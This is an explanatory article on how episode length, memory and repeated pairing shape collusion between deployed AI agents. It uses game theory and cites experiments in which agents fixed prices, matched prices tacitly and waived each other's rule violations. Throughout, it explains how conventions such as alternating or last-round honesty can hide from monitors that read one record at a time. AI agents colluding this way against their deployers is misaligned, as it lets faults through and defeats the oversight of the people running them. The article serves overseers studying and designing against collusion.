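# How episode length, memory and repeated pairing affect collusion between deployed AI agents

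## Collusion between deployed AI agents and three settings that shape it

AI agents collude when two or more of them act together for their own reward, against the purpose or rules their deployers set. An agent here is a language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through tools and observe the result. Agents can collude without being instructed to and without discussing it. When they meet repeatedly, they can settle into an implicit convention, an unstated pattern of behaviour that each follows because it expects the others to. Deployers control three settings that affect whether such a convention can form and last: how long each run of interaction lasts, what the agents remember, and whether the same agents keep meeting.

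Words like "collude" and "expect" suggest a mind with intentions, but most recent definitions try to avoid assuming one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses such terms only for a pattern of behaviour and its effects. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) broke the ordinary notion of collusion into secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. They kept only the last, because the harm is the same without secrecy and an artificial system may have no intentions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) lets a system's operator decide which actions count as harmful, instead of relying on the agents' supposed preferences. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measures collusion from the deployer's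 side, as the drop in the system's intended objective when a coalition steers away from it. It calls collusion "unprompted" when nothing in the agents' instructions points to another goal but their behaviour serves one anyway.

### Where agents already meet

The best figures come from software development on GitHub, where programmers keep shared code. Someone usually reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it is added to the code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified about 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents from January 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI. Fewer than a hundred were AI-reviewed in the first quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of that year, AI products reviewed 57,080 pull requests made by the same product and 25,492 made by other products.

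AI coding products differ widely in which products review their pull requests. Copilot itself reviewed 95.7% of Copilot's AI-reviewed pull requests, while other products reviewed almost all of those from Cursor and Claude Code. This is a loose kind of repeated pairing, since two runs of the same product need not share any memory. Humans may also have reviewed the same code. The figures show an opportunity for collusion but do not measure collusion itself.

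There is less evidence from outside software. From consultations with firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect agents to each other by design. Their agents interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and coding tools split work among several short-lived agents. Consumers' own agents have also begun to use companies' services as customers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy, but its experiments indicate the scale already technically possible. Swarms of up to 80 agents worked on one code repository for twelve hours, and in another test 45 agents searched for software vulnerabilities and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum.

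### Agreement, tacit coordination and shared error

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents colluded in two ways. Three to eight agents with the same costs set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

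The deal over the back-channel is explicit collusion. The matching is what *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls tacit, where firms watch and match each other's moves without direct communication. An overseer who reads messages can find the deal, but in the other market there is no message to find. (Equal prices do not prove collusion by themselves. Competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards a single price, so the telling sign is a common price that stays well above cost.)

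Tacit coordination does not require a shared past. People who must choose the same option without talking often pick the one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same effect in more than 20 models. A convention also depends on history, because agents base their expectations for next time on what they did last time.

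In practice, explicit and tacit collusion overlap. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents verified each other's code under a rule that they could accept work only after seeing its complete log. The channel was too small to send a complete log, so they could comply only by rejecting the work, but the reward favoured acceptance. Some pairs agreed in the chat to accept summaries. In others, one agent privately relaxed the rule, with the same result. Agents' messages are also a poor guide to whether they collude. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, where collusion arose without instruction, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned collusion in their messages but then often chose actions that were not collusive.

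Two agents can also let the same fault through with no convention between them, simply because they are bad at the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that judge the same false claim. If they wrongly accept it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

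If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. This share can rise to at most 5%, when the worse model makes every error the better one makes. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the formula gives roughly 2.1%, four times the uncorrelated rate.

Buying the two checkers from different vendors does not reliably prevent them from making the same mistakes. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors, but their rate of joint mistakes was 8.9%, against 9.8% or 8.4% within families, depending on the method. Using more accurate models also helps less than one would hope, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their mistakes are more alike. The overlap also depends on the task. In *CyberDual* (2026), a test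 of code reviewers against planted attacks, two Claude models missed mostly the same attacks in one setting and mostly different ones in another.

A convention differs from a shared blind spot in that it depends on the partner. Rose and colleagues offer two definitions, and the stricter one is causal. It requires that the harmful action stop when the agent no longer has what it learned from the others, including what it saw of their past actions. A harmful action caused by a blind spot would continue, because a model that cannot see a fault will also overlook it in a stranger's work. Rose and colleagues use a weaker, correlational definition for their own measurements, since an overseer cannot always rerun events with one message missing.

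### Two checkers

A small example makes the incentives exact. Two agents, A and B, check each other's work. Each piece of work contains a fault, the partner finds it, and the partner then either reports it or waives it. The deployer rewards agents for work that passes and for faults that they catch. The numbers are invented, with A's reward first in each cell:

| | B waives | B reports |
|---|---|---|
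| **A waives** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waives, A gets 3 for waiving and 5 for reporting. If B reports, A gets 0 for waiving and 1 for reporting. A gets more by reporting in either case, and the same holds for B, so both report and each gets 1. Both reporting is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both had waived, each would have got 3 instead.

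Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had kept quiet. For the checkers, waiving is "cooperation", the usual term for the mutually helpful move, and reporting is "defection".

Cooperation between the agents here harms someone outside the game, although most discussions of the dilemma treat cooperation as the good outcome. When both agents waive, they collect 6 between them and two faults go through. When one reports, they collect 5 and one fault goes through. When both report, they collect 2 and no faults go through. The agents' joint ranking of the outcomes is therefore the reverse of the overseer's. This is also why an experiment in which language models cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma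 does not by itself show harmful collusion. It shows that they can sustain cooperation, and whether that is welcome depends on who is harmed.

Cahyono's pairs are the nearest real counterpart, but his agents faced no dilemma in breaking the rule. They earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true state of the partner's work, and most of the work was sound, so accepting usually earned the points whatever the partner did. That gave them a reason to break the rule. In the table above, each checker gives up a certain gain each time it waives (2 if its partner also waives, 1 if its partner reports), so it needs some reason to waive.

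If two agents will never meet again, neither has a reason to be lenient, and the payoffs alone lead each to report the other, as the overseer wants. If they expect to meet again, an agent that reports its partner now may lose that partner's leniency later. Under the conditions of game theory's folk theorem, that prospect can be enough to keep both from reporting.

### Episode length, memory and pairing

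An episode is a bounded run of interaction, in either training or deployment. A training episode is the span over which the developer adds up reward. A deployment episode is the span before the operator clears the agent's context, which is the text the model takes as input when it acts. The two can differ widely in length. For example, a developer might train an agent on single reviews, and a customer might then leave it running for a week.

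The horizon is how much future interaction an agent faces or believes it faces, and it is different from both lengths. A common way to express it is the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), so δ = 0.5 gives two rounds and δ = 0.9 gives ten.

Agents' memory varies in how far back it goes and where it is stored. Recall length is the number of past rounds or episodes that an agent can consult when it acts. Persistent memory is any record that outlasts an episode and affects later behaviour. It includes saved transcripts, private notes, comments in shared files, and the model's weights if further training changes them.

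Pairing determines which agents interact. The operator can keep an agent with the same partner (fixed pairing) or reassign partners from a pool (rotation).

Episode length, memory and repeated pairing are separate settings, and treating them as a single scale from brief to long-lasting leads to mistakes. Suppose the operator clears the contexts of two checkers, A and B, after every review but lets them save notes. Each deployment episode lasts minutes. But if A's notes record that B waived the last three faults, the relationship resumes the next morning. The horizon then lasts as long as the notes and the pairing do, so the short episodes do very little to limit collusion.

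If A loses its notes but still meets B every day, it cannot recall their earlier meetings or answer yesterday's report with one of its own. But the pair still has a long future together, B may have kept a record, and both may have brought the same habits from training. If A instead works in one unbroken context for a week with a new partner every hour, its memory and episode are both long, but it has almost no future with any single partner unless all the partners read a common log.

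Published studies use these terms differently. Cahyono calls each checking task an episode, but his agents keep their whole history in context across up to thirteen tasks. Under the definition above, the whole sequence is one deployment episode with up to thirteen rounds. A reader who assumed that Cahyono used "episode" in the same sense would conclude that collusion had survived up to twelve resets, when there were none.

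### What a single episode leaves out

If the overseer finds a fault in the record of one review that B did not report, that is weak evidence of collusion, because honest reviewers often miss faults too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source code, each with a bug that humans had confirmed. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, so it missed about 28% without any collusion. If A and B each miss faults at that rate, independently, both will stay silent in about 8% of episodes.

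If a single checker's misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about three in a million. The true chance is higher because misses cluster. The same agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that require knowledge of distant parts of the code. A run that long would still suggest collusion, though a single miss hardly does. Cahyono therefore counts a pair's collusion as formed only at the second mutual acceptance, since the first may be an isolated judgment.

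A convention can also make each record look normal on its own. Suppose A reports and B waives on Monday, they swap roles on Tuesday, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 per episode, less than the 3 from constant waiving but well above the 1 from honest reporting. Any one day's record shows one fault caught and one missed, roughly what a mediocre pair of reviewers would produce, so an overseer can detect the collusion only from the order of the days.

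Cartels of human firms do the same. The OECD (2025), the intergovernmental economic organisation, lists companies that seem to take turns winning among the warning signs of rigged public tenders. It advises officials to review past tenders periodically, because a pattern over time is a better indicator than suspicion about a single tender.

A more capable monitor cannot fully make up for reading only one record at a time. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) proves that the accuracy of any such monitor has a ceiling that depends on how much the records of clean and violating runs differ. If they do not differ, the monitor can only guess. Xu's cases are mainly leaks of private data between users, but the bound applies equally to a fault that an agent deliberately lets pass, if the record looks just like that of an honest miss.

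Reading many episodes together removes that obstacle but creates another, because a suspicious pattern can have an innocent cause. The OECD warns that its signs of collusion are not proof, since a firm may have skipped a tender because it was busy. Similarly, two checkers that have been silent for ten days may have a convention of staying silent, or they may have spent those days on code that neither understands.

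## How expected future dealings hold a convention together

If the two checkers expect to meet again, each can make its leniency depend on how the other has behaved. The bluntest way is a permanent trigger strategy, in which each checker waives the other's faults until either one reports a fault, then reports in every later round. If both follow this rule, they let each other's faults through for as long as they keep meeting. The punishment never happens, so an overseer who reads the record finds no evidence of the threat that keeps the pair silent.

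### When waiving pays

Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with letters:

- R (reward): each checker's payoff when both waive, 3 in the example.
- T (temptation): the payoff for reporting a partner that waives, 5.
- P (punishment): each checker's payoff when both report, 1.
- S ("sucker's payoff"): the payoff for waiving while the partner reports, 0.

Suppose B follows the trigger strategy and A is deciding whether to keep waiving. If A waives throughout, it gets R now, R in the next round with probability δ, R in the round after that with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). If A reports now, it gets T once. B then reports in every later round, A can do no better than report too, and each later round brings only P. Waiving is at least as good when

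R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is A's immediate gain from reporting, and the denominator is that gain plus R−P, the amount A loses in each later round. For the two checkers, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5, which means an expected two rounds including the current one. At δ = 0.9, an expected ten rounds, A gets 30 in total by waiving and 14 by reporting.

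If the deployer raises the lone reporter's payoff, T, from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to (9−3)/(9−1) = 0.75, which corresponds to an expected length of four rounds. The increase makes constant waiving harder to sustain but turn-taking more attractive. Checkers who take turns reporting now average 4.5 per round, compared with 3 if both always waive. The checker whose turn it is to waive gets S in this round and T in the next. If it reports out of turn, it gets P in this round and every later one. Turn-taking is therefore stable when δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P), which is 0.25 when T is 5 and 0.125 when T is 9.

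*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) notes that economists often exclude this case by assuming that 2R > T+S. The paper's survey of laboratory experiments includes two in which players could sustain turn-taking but not constant cooperation. The players showed some signs of alternating, but not enough to show whether people reliably arrive at turn-taking.

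The punishment need not last forever. If the checkers report for two rounds after a breach and then go back to waiving, a checker that breaches gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, provided those rounds happen. This deters a breach when δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment would deter a breach only if the next round were certain. Shorter punishments need a longer expected relationship.

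In these formulas δ can also stand for patience. If an agent values a reward in the next round half as much as one now, and the chance of a next round is 0.9, its effective δ is 0.45, just under the threshold for mutual waiving. The agent's own estimate of the future also matters. Two checkers that will work together for a month have no reason to be lenient if each believes that today's review is the last. The derivation also assumes that the partner stays the same and that each agent can tell whether anyone has ever broken the convention. The condition changes if partners change or memories are shorter.

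### What the folk theorem covers

The trigger strategy is one case of a general result that game theorists call the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version that uses the same threat. If the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each of them more than some one-shot Nash equilibrium does. They do this by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good.

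Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to everything above a lower bar, the minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player that responds as well as it can. Write mᵢ for player i's minimax payoff and gᵢ(aₜ) for its payoff in round t, when the players take the joint action aₜ. Its average payoff over the repeated game is

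(1−δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹ gᵢ(aₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Now let (v₁, v₂) be any pair of payoffs that two players can reach by mixing joint actions, with v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂. The theorem is that there is some δ* < 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs v₁ and v₂. (The players reach them exactly if they can act on a shared random signal, and approximately if they cannot.)

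"Subgame-perfect" means each player's strategy is its best choice after every possible history, including those in which someone has broken the convention. This rules out empty threats. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, both players hold each other to the minimax for a fixed number of rounds after a breach and then return to the convention. A player that refuses to join the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, which lets the group reward those who punish without rewarding the offender.

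The minimax payoff for each checker is 1. A checker that always reports gets at least 1, and it can get no more than 1 if its partner always reports. Since the one-shot equilibrium also pays 1, no credible threat can be harsher than Friedman's simpler one. If δ is high enough, the checkers can sustain constant waiving (3 each), turn-taking (2.5 each) or a shared schedule on which both waive one review in ten (1.2 each). They can also report every fault, which is an equilibrium at any δ.

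The theorem therefore identifies outcomes that can be stable but does not predict which of them will occur. In lecture notes titled *Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) warns that nobody has a "right" to assume that the best collusive equilibrium will come about. His example is a market in which n sellers have equal costs and the one with the lowest price takes all the customers. Any price between cost and the monopoly price is sustainable when δ ≥ 1−1/n, so two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 and eight need at least 0.875. Patient sellers can also sustain a price above the monopoly price, where they all earn less than they would at the monopoly price. A deployer can infer little more from a high δ than that collusion is possible, though a low enough δ rules it out.

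### A known last round

Suppose the operator tells both checkers that they will review each other's work exactly ten times. In the tenth review, neither has any future leniency to lose, so both report. In the ninth, each knows that the other will report in the tenth whatever happens now, so waiving earns no leniency later, and both report again. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to the eighth review and so on back to the first. A convention that is stable when the relationship ends at random after ten rounds on average therefore collapses when both checkers know it will last exactly ten.

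The argument holds for any known number of rounds, so the convention unravels over a thousand reviews just as it does over ten. It also holds if the agents know only the maximum. If a session usually ends at random but both agents know that it cannot pass round 500, the unravelling starts from round 500. But the argument needs two further assumptions, and either can fail in practice.

The argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round requires the one-shot game to have a single equilibrium. Ray gives a two-round game in which cooperation can survive because the one-shot game has two equilibria, so players can be punished in the last round. Each player chooses C, D or E. If both choose C, each gets 5, but either could get 6 by switching to E. In a single round, both choosing D is an equilibrium that gives each player 4, and both choosing E is another that gives each player 1. The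 players can then agree, or simply come to expect, that they will choose C in the first round and D in the second, unless someone cheats in the first, in which case both choose E in the second. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, so C is stable in the first round if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game of this kind allows nearly every outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless one. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later worked out exactly when that holds. The checkers' dilemma alone does not qualify, because its only equilibrium is for both checkers to report. But agents that review each other's work usually do other things together. If they also have to settle on a common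 format or a division of tasks, and more than one arrangement would be an equilibrium, they can punish an earlier report by settling on a bad arrangement at the end.

Backward induction also requires each player to be sure how the other will behave. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that doubt about a partner's options, motives or behaviour can produce cooperation in a game with a known end. With the checkers' payoffs, a small doubt is enough. Suppose A thinks training may have left B with a fixed habit of following the trigger strategy, even in the last round. Over ten rounds with such a partner, A gets 30 by following the trigger strategy itself and 14 by always reporting. With a partner that always reports, A gets 9 by following the trigger strategy and 10 by always reporting. A therefore risks 1 to gain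 16 by following the trigger strategy, so it should start by waiving if it thinks the chance that B has this habit is above 1 in 17, about 6%.

A does better still if it waives for nine rounds and reports in the tenth. B may reason in the same way, and each then has an interest in passing for the lenient type until close to the end, because an early report would reveal that it is not. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a suitable kind of odd partner, however improbable, can support any payoffs above the minimax in a long enough two-player game. The prediction therefore depends heavily on which kinds of odd partner the agents consider possible, which the theory does not specify.

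Doubt about the length of the game can also sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.) An operator who caps a session but tells only one agent has not created the conditions for unravelling.

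### When agents see only noisy outcomes

So far each checker has known exactly what the other did, but firms in a cartel often don't know what their rivals did. In a 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, firms agree to hold back output but see only the market price, which falls if a rival overproduces or if demand happens to be weak. The firms hold back while the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they compete for a set period and then hold back again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows from weak demand, and the firms know this. They still have to fight it, because otherwise each firm would gain by cheating.

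The checkers can face the same problem. Suppose each sees only whether a fault came to light. A report always reveals the fault, but in 10% of the rounds where both checkers waive, an automated test reveals it anyway. Assume the test does not change their rewards for that round. Under the permanent trigger strategy, each false alarm ends the convention, which affects incentives in the same way as a lower chance of another round. The condition becomes 0.9δ ≥ 0.5, so the threshold for δ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56.

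The false alarms reduce the pair's payoff by more than that small change suggests. At δ = 0.9, each checker could expect 30 from the relationship without false alarms, but only about 20.5 with them. If the checkers punish for only two rounds and then resume, each can expect about 27, and the punishment is still strong enough to deter a real report. One round would be too weak. Noise thus favours agents that forgive quickly. It also adds spells of honest reporting to the record of a working convention, so a few diligent days after an incident give an overseer no evidence that the convention has ended.

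People make a similar adjustment in the laboratory. Dal Bó and Fréchette review one set of experiments in which a computer randomly reversed some of the players' choices, with a probability of one in eight in most of the noisy games. Strategies that tolerate a first bad outcome or return to cooperation after punishing accounted for about 74% of behaviour with noise and 47% without. It is less clear whether noise reduces cooperation. One study found that cooperation and earnings fell as the signal got worse, while two others found no loss of earnings. In all of these studies, cooperation harmed nobody outside the game.

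### How people respond to the length of a game

The same is true of the larger body of experiments on game length. In a typical one, subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for money with a fixed partner, and after each round the game continues with a known probability. When the game ends, they start a new one with someone else. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects, under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability.

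A longer expected future raised cooperation, but mostly among people who had played before. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many subjects would cooperate in the first round of a game. Between subjects' first game and their fifteenth, the estimate fell from 49% to 20% when games were expected to be short (δ = 0.105) and rose from 62% to 81% when they were expected to be long (δ = 0.895). Subjects also carried expectations from one partner to the next, and were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their last partner had done so.

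The theoretical threshold helped only a little in predicting behaviour. In the seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 14% where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium and 49% where it was high enough. Even at δ = 0.875, which was well above the threshold for every set of payoffs, first-round cooperation ranged from 86% with one set to about a third with others.

Much of that variation comes from the risk of being the only one to cooperate. The formula for the threshold δ does not include S, yet subjects cooperated less when S was lower. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore ask how confident a player must be that its partner follows the trigger strategy before cooperating beats constant defection. A checker must be completely certain at δ = 0.5, but needs only 50% confidence at δ = 0.6 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. If the deployer fines a checker for waiving a fault that its partner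 reports, so that S falls from 0 to −5, the threshold for δ stays at 0.5, but the confidence needed at δ = 0.9 rises from about 6% to 27%. The fine therefore makes a convention harder to start, but does not break up one in which both checkers are already sure of each other.

High cooperation appeared only where the required confidence was low. Some subjects defected even under the most favourable conditions, and measured traits such as altruism and attitude to risk did not reliably explain who did. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko say it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

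A higher continuation probability also makes games longer on average, so the extra cooperation might come from length alone. Dal Bó tested this in 2005 by comparing games that ended at random with games of the same expected length and a known end. Subjects cooperated significantly more when the end was random. Later results are less consistent. In one comparison, subjects contributed no more to a shared pot when the end was random than when it was known, though their contributions dropped more sharply as a known end approached.

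The most detailed evidence on games with a known last round comes from Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. In the "easy" version, a player gained little by defecting on a cooperator and lost little by cooperating with a defector. Both amounts were larger in the "difficult" version. The table shows the share of subjects who cooperated.

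| Game | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

If subjects had followed backward induction, every figure would be near zero, but only the last-round figures are. Most subjects came to cooperate until some late round and then defect for the rest of the game. If two checkers behaved this way, an overseer who inspected only the final reviews of each session would see the checkers' most honest work.

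Embrey and colleagues designed their experiment to test the common explanation that people cooperate because they cannot reason backwards through many rounds. They chose the payoffs so that cooperating required the same confidence in the partner, about 41%, in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation at the start, but the two games did not differ significantly. Length mattered mainly because it made a cooperative partner worth more, so a change in the payoffs can offset a doubling of the number of rounds.

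Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, leaving aside defections in round one, the most common breakdown point moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations of the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% after long experience, while fifth-round cooperation fell to 9%. In the other three versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. The subjects were students who learned from a few dozen games, and language models may respond quite differently to a known end.

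## How much an agent must remember for a convention to hold

A checker following the permanent trigger strategy needs to know only whether anyone has broken the convention. That is one bit of information, and the checker's own last action can store it. Suppose each checker sees only the previous round, waives if both waived, and reports otherwise. After a single report, both report in the next round. Each then sees a round in which both reported, so both keep reporting indefinitely without needing a record of the original breach.

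This works only if each checker sees its own last action as well as its partner's. If it sees only the partner's, the nearest rule it can follow is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. A partner that reports once and then goes back to waiving gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Tit-for-tat deters this only if 3δ ≥ 2, so the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. Above 0.67, the threat to retaliate is not fully credible. If both checkers copy each other after a breach, they alternate between 5 and 0, and the checker that did not breach would do better to overlook it.

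Tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which rules that, like tit-for-tat, react only to a partner's last n moves can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. Even a partner with a longer memory can't gain by deviating from that cooperation.

### The length of the punishment

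With the checkers' payoffs, the condition for a two-round punishment was δ + δ² ≥ 1. Each further round of punishment costs the offender another 2 if that round takes place, so a punishment of k rounds deters a breach when

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) offers a way to count the memory each rule needs. It describes a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. Each state specifies an action, and the partner's move determines the next state. A machine that always waives has one state. Tit-for-tat and the permanent trigger need two each, and a three-round punishment needs at least four, one for normal play and one for each round of punishment.

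| Length of punishment | Lowest δ that deters a breach | Expected number of rounds at that δ | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | none below 1 | – | 2 |
| 2 rounds | 0.62 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 3 rounds | 0.54 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 4 rounds | 0.52 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |

Of the punishments that can sustain a convention, permanent punishment needs the least memory, because an agent that forgives after a set time must count the rounds of punishment. The extra memory can be worthwhile when agents see only noisy outcomes, because a false alarm then interrupts the convention instead of ending it.

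### When unused memory has a cost

Rubinstein's main result concerns players who care first about their average payoff per round and only then about having fewer states in their machines, and who can change machines at any point in the game. Such players cannot sustain constant waiving. While both checkers waive, neither enters its punishing state, so each can drop that state without lowering its payoff. But a checker without that state waives whatever happens, so its partner gains by reporting.

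Turn-taking survives because the threat that enforces it needs no extra memory. Suppose A reports until B has waived, then waives once and starts again, and B does the same one step out of phase. If B reports out of turn, A stays in its reporting state, which it uses in every cycle anyway. Rubinstein proved that the only stable outcomes are endless defection and cycles in which one player defects while the other cooperates, provided that the cycles earn both players more than endless defection would.

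The result depends on players being free to drop states during the game. If they must keep the machine they start with, they can open with a round of mutual punishment, which puts the punishing state to use, and then cooperate. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analyse this less demanding kind of equilibrium in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. The result also depends on players preferring machines with fewer states. Without that preference, finite machines can sustain essentially everything that the folk theorem allows. An AI agent that regularly deletes the notes it has not used is probably the closest match to Rubinstein's players.

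### Too little memory to count to the end

Limited memory can also protect a convention when the last round is known. In a ten-round game, backward induction begins with the temptation to waive nine times and report in the tenth round. A machine with fewer than ten states cannot do this, because it cannot distinguish the tenth round from the nine earlier ones in which its partner did the same thing.

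Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive even when the limit on memory is high. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact statement. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' machines have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium with payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation, in which players choose their machines partly at random. The upper limit is far above the T states a player needs to count the rounds. Once the number of states grows exponentially with T, the ordinary result for the finite game returns, which is defection in every round.

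Recall length and the number of states measure memory differently. Each round of the checkers' game has four possible outcomes, so a checker that sees the last m rounds can distinguish up to 4ᵐ histories, which is over a million for m = 10. But if both checkers waive in every round, a checker with m = 10 sees the same history in round 11 as in round 500. It can tell which round is last only if the count appears elsewhere, such as on a ticket labelled "review 500 of 500". An operator who shortens recall to prevent collusion may therefore remove the information that would have made the convention unravel.

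### Recall of one round, or of several

Constant waiving is only one of the conventions that the folk theorem allows. In *Repeated games with one-memory*, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) proved that the whole theorem holds even if players remember only one round, provided that they are patient and can vary their actions by very small amounts (rich action sets). Some of their results for two players also require a punishment common to both.

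Having many possible actions matters because players can then encode the entire past in the last action. A seller might charge 10.00 if nobody has ever cheated and 10.01 if somebody has, with almost no loss of profit. Two checkers that can only waive or report can't encode the past this way, but they may be able to if they also attach a written comment or a score with decimals.

When there are only a few possible actions, one round of recall can fail, and a longer recall may not help. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, illustrate this with turn-taking. Suppose the checkers take turns, threaten to report forever after a breach, and can see the last five rounds. If the oldest of those rounds shows a breach and the other four follow the schedule, both checkers should now report. But the checker whose turn it would have been to waive can still do so while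 its partner reports as punishment, which looks the same as a normal turn. By the next round the breach has dropped out of view, and turn-taking resumes. A patient checker will give up 1 to end the punishment this way, so the threat is not credible. With a recall of fifty rounds, the same thing happens when the breach is fifty rounds old.

Constant waiving avoids this problem because a round looks clean only if both checkers waive, which neither can bring about alone. For other conventions, Barlo and colleagues have the players perform distinctive sequences of actions every so often, which the paper compares to rituals. The players can then tell from any recent stretch of play which plan is in force and whom to punish. This lets patient players with a fixed, finite recall come as close as they like to any payoffs above the minimax in pure strategies (where nobody randomises), though getting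 closer may require a longer recall. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), extends the result to the lower minimax that applies when players can randomise.

These theorems assume that players see each other's actions accurately. When players see only noisy public signals, finite recall can be a constraint. Barlo and colleagues cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota on a prisoner's dilemma in which, for some parameters, constant defection is the only symmetric equilibrium of a certain type with finite memory, however patient the players are. Unlimited recall allows other equilibria. The noisy version of the checkers' game avoids this problem because a fault is always revealed while both checkers report, so the latest signal is enough to sustain a permanent punishment.

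### A partner with a longer memory

An operator may give one agent a long memory and the other a short one. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that the first agent gains nothing from its longer memory when the two repeat the same game indefinitely and care about their average payoff.

Let H₀ be the recent history that both A and B can see, and H₁ the older history that only B remembers. B takes action y with probability P(y | H₀, H₁). Averaging over the older histories gives

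P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) P(H₁ | H₀), summed over H₁.

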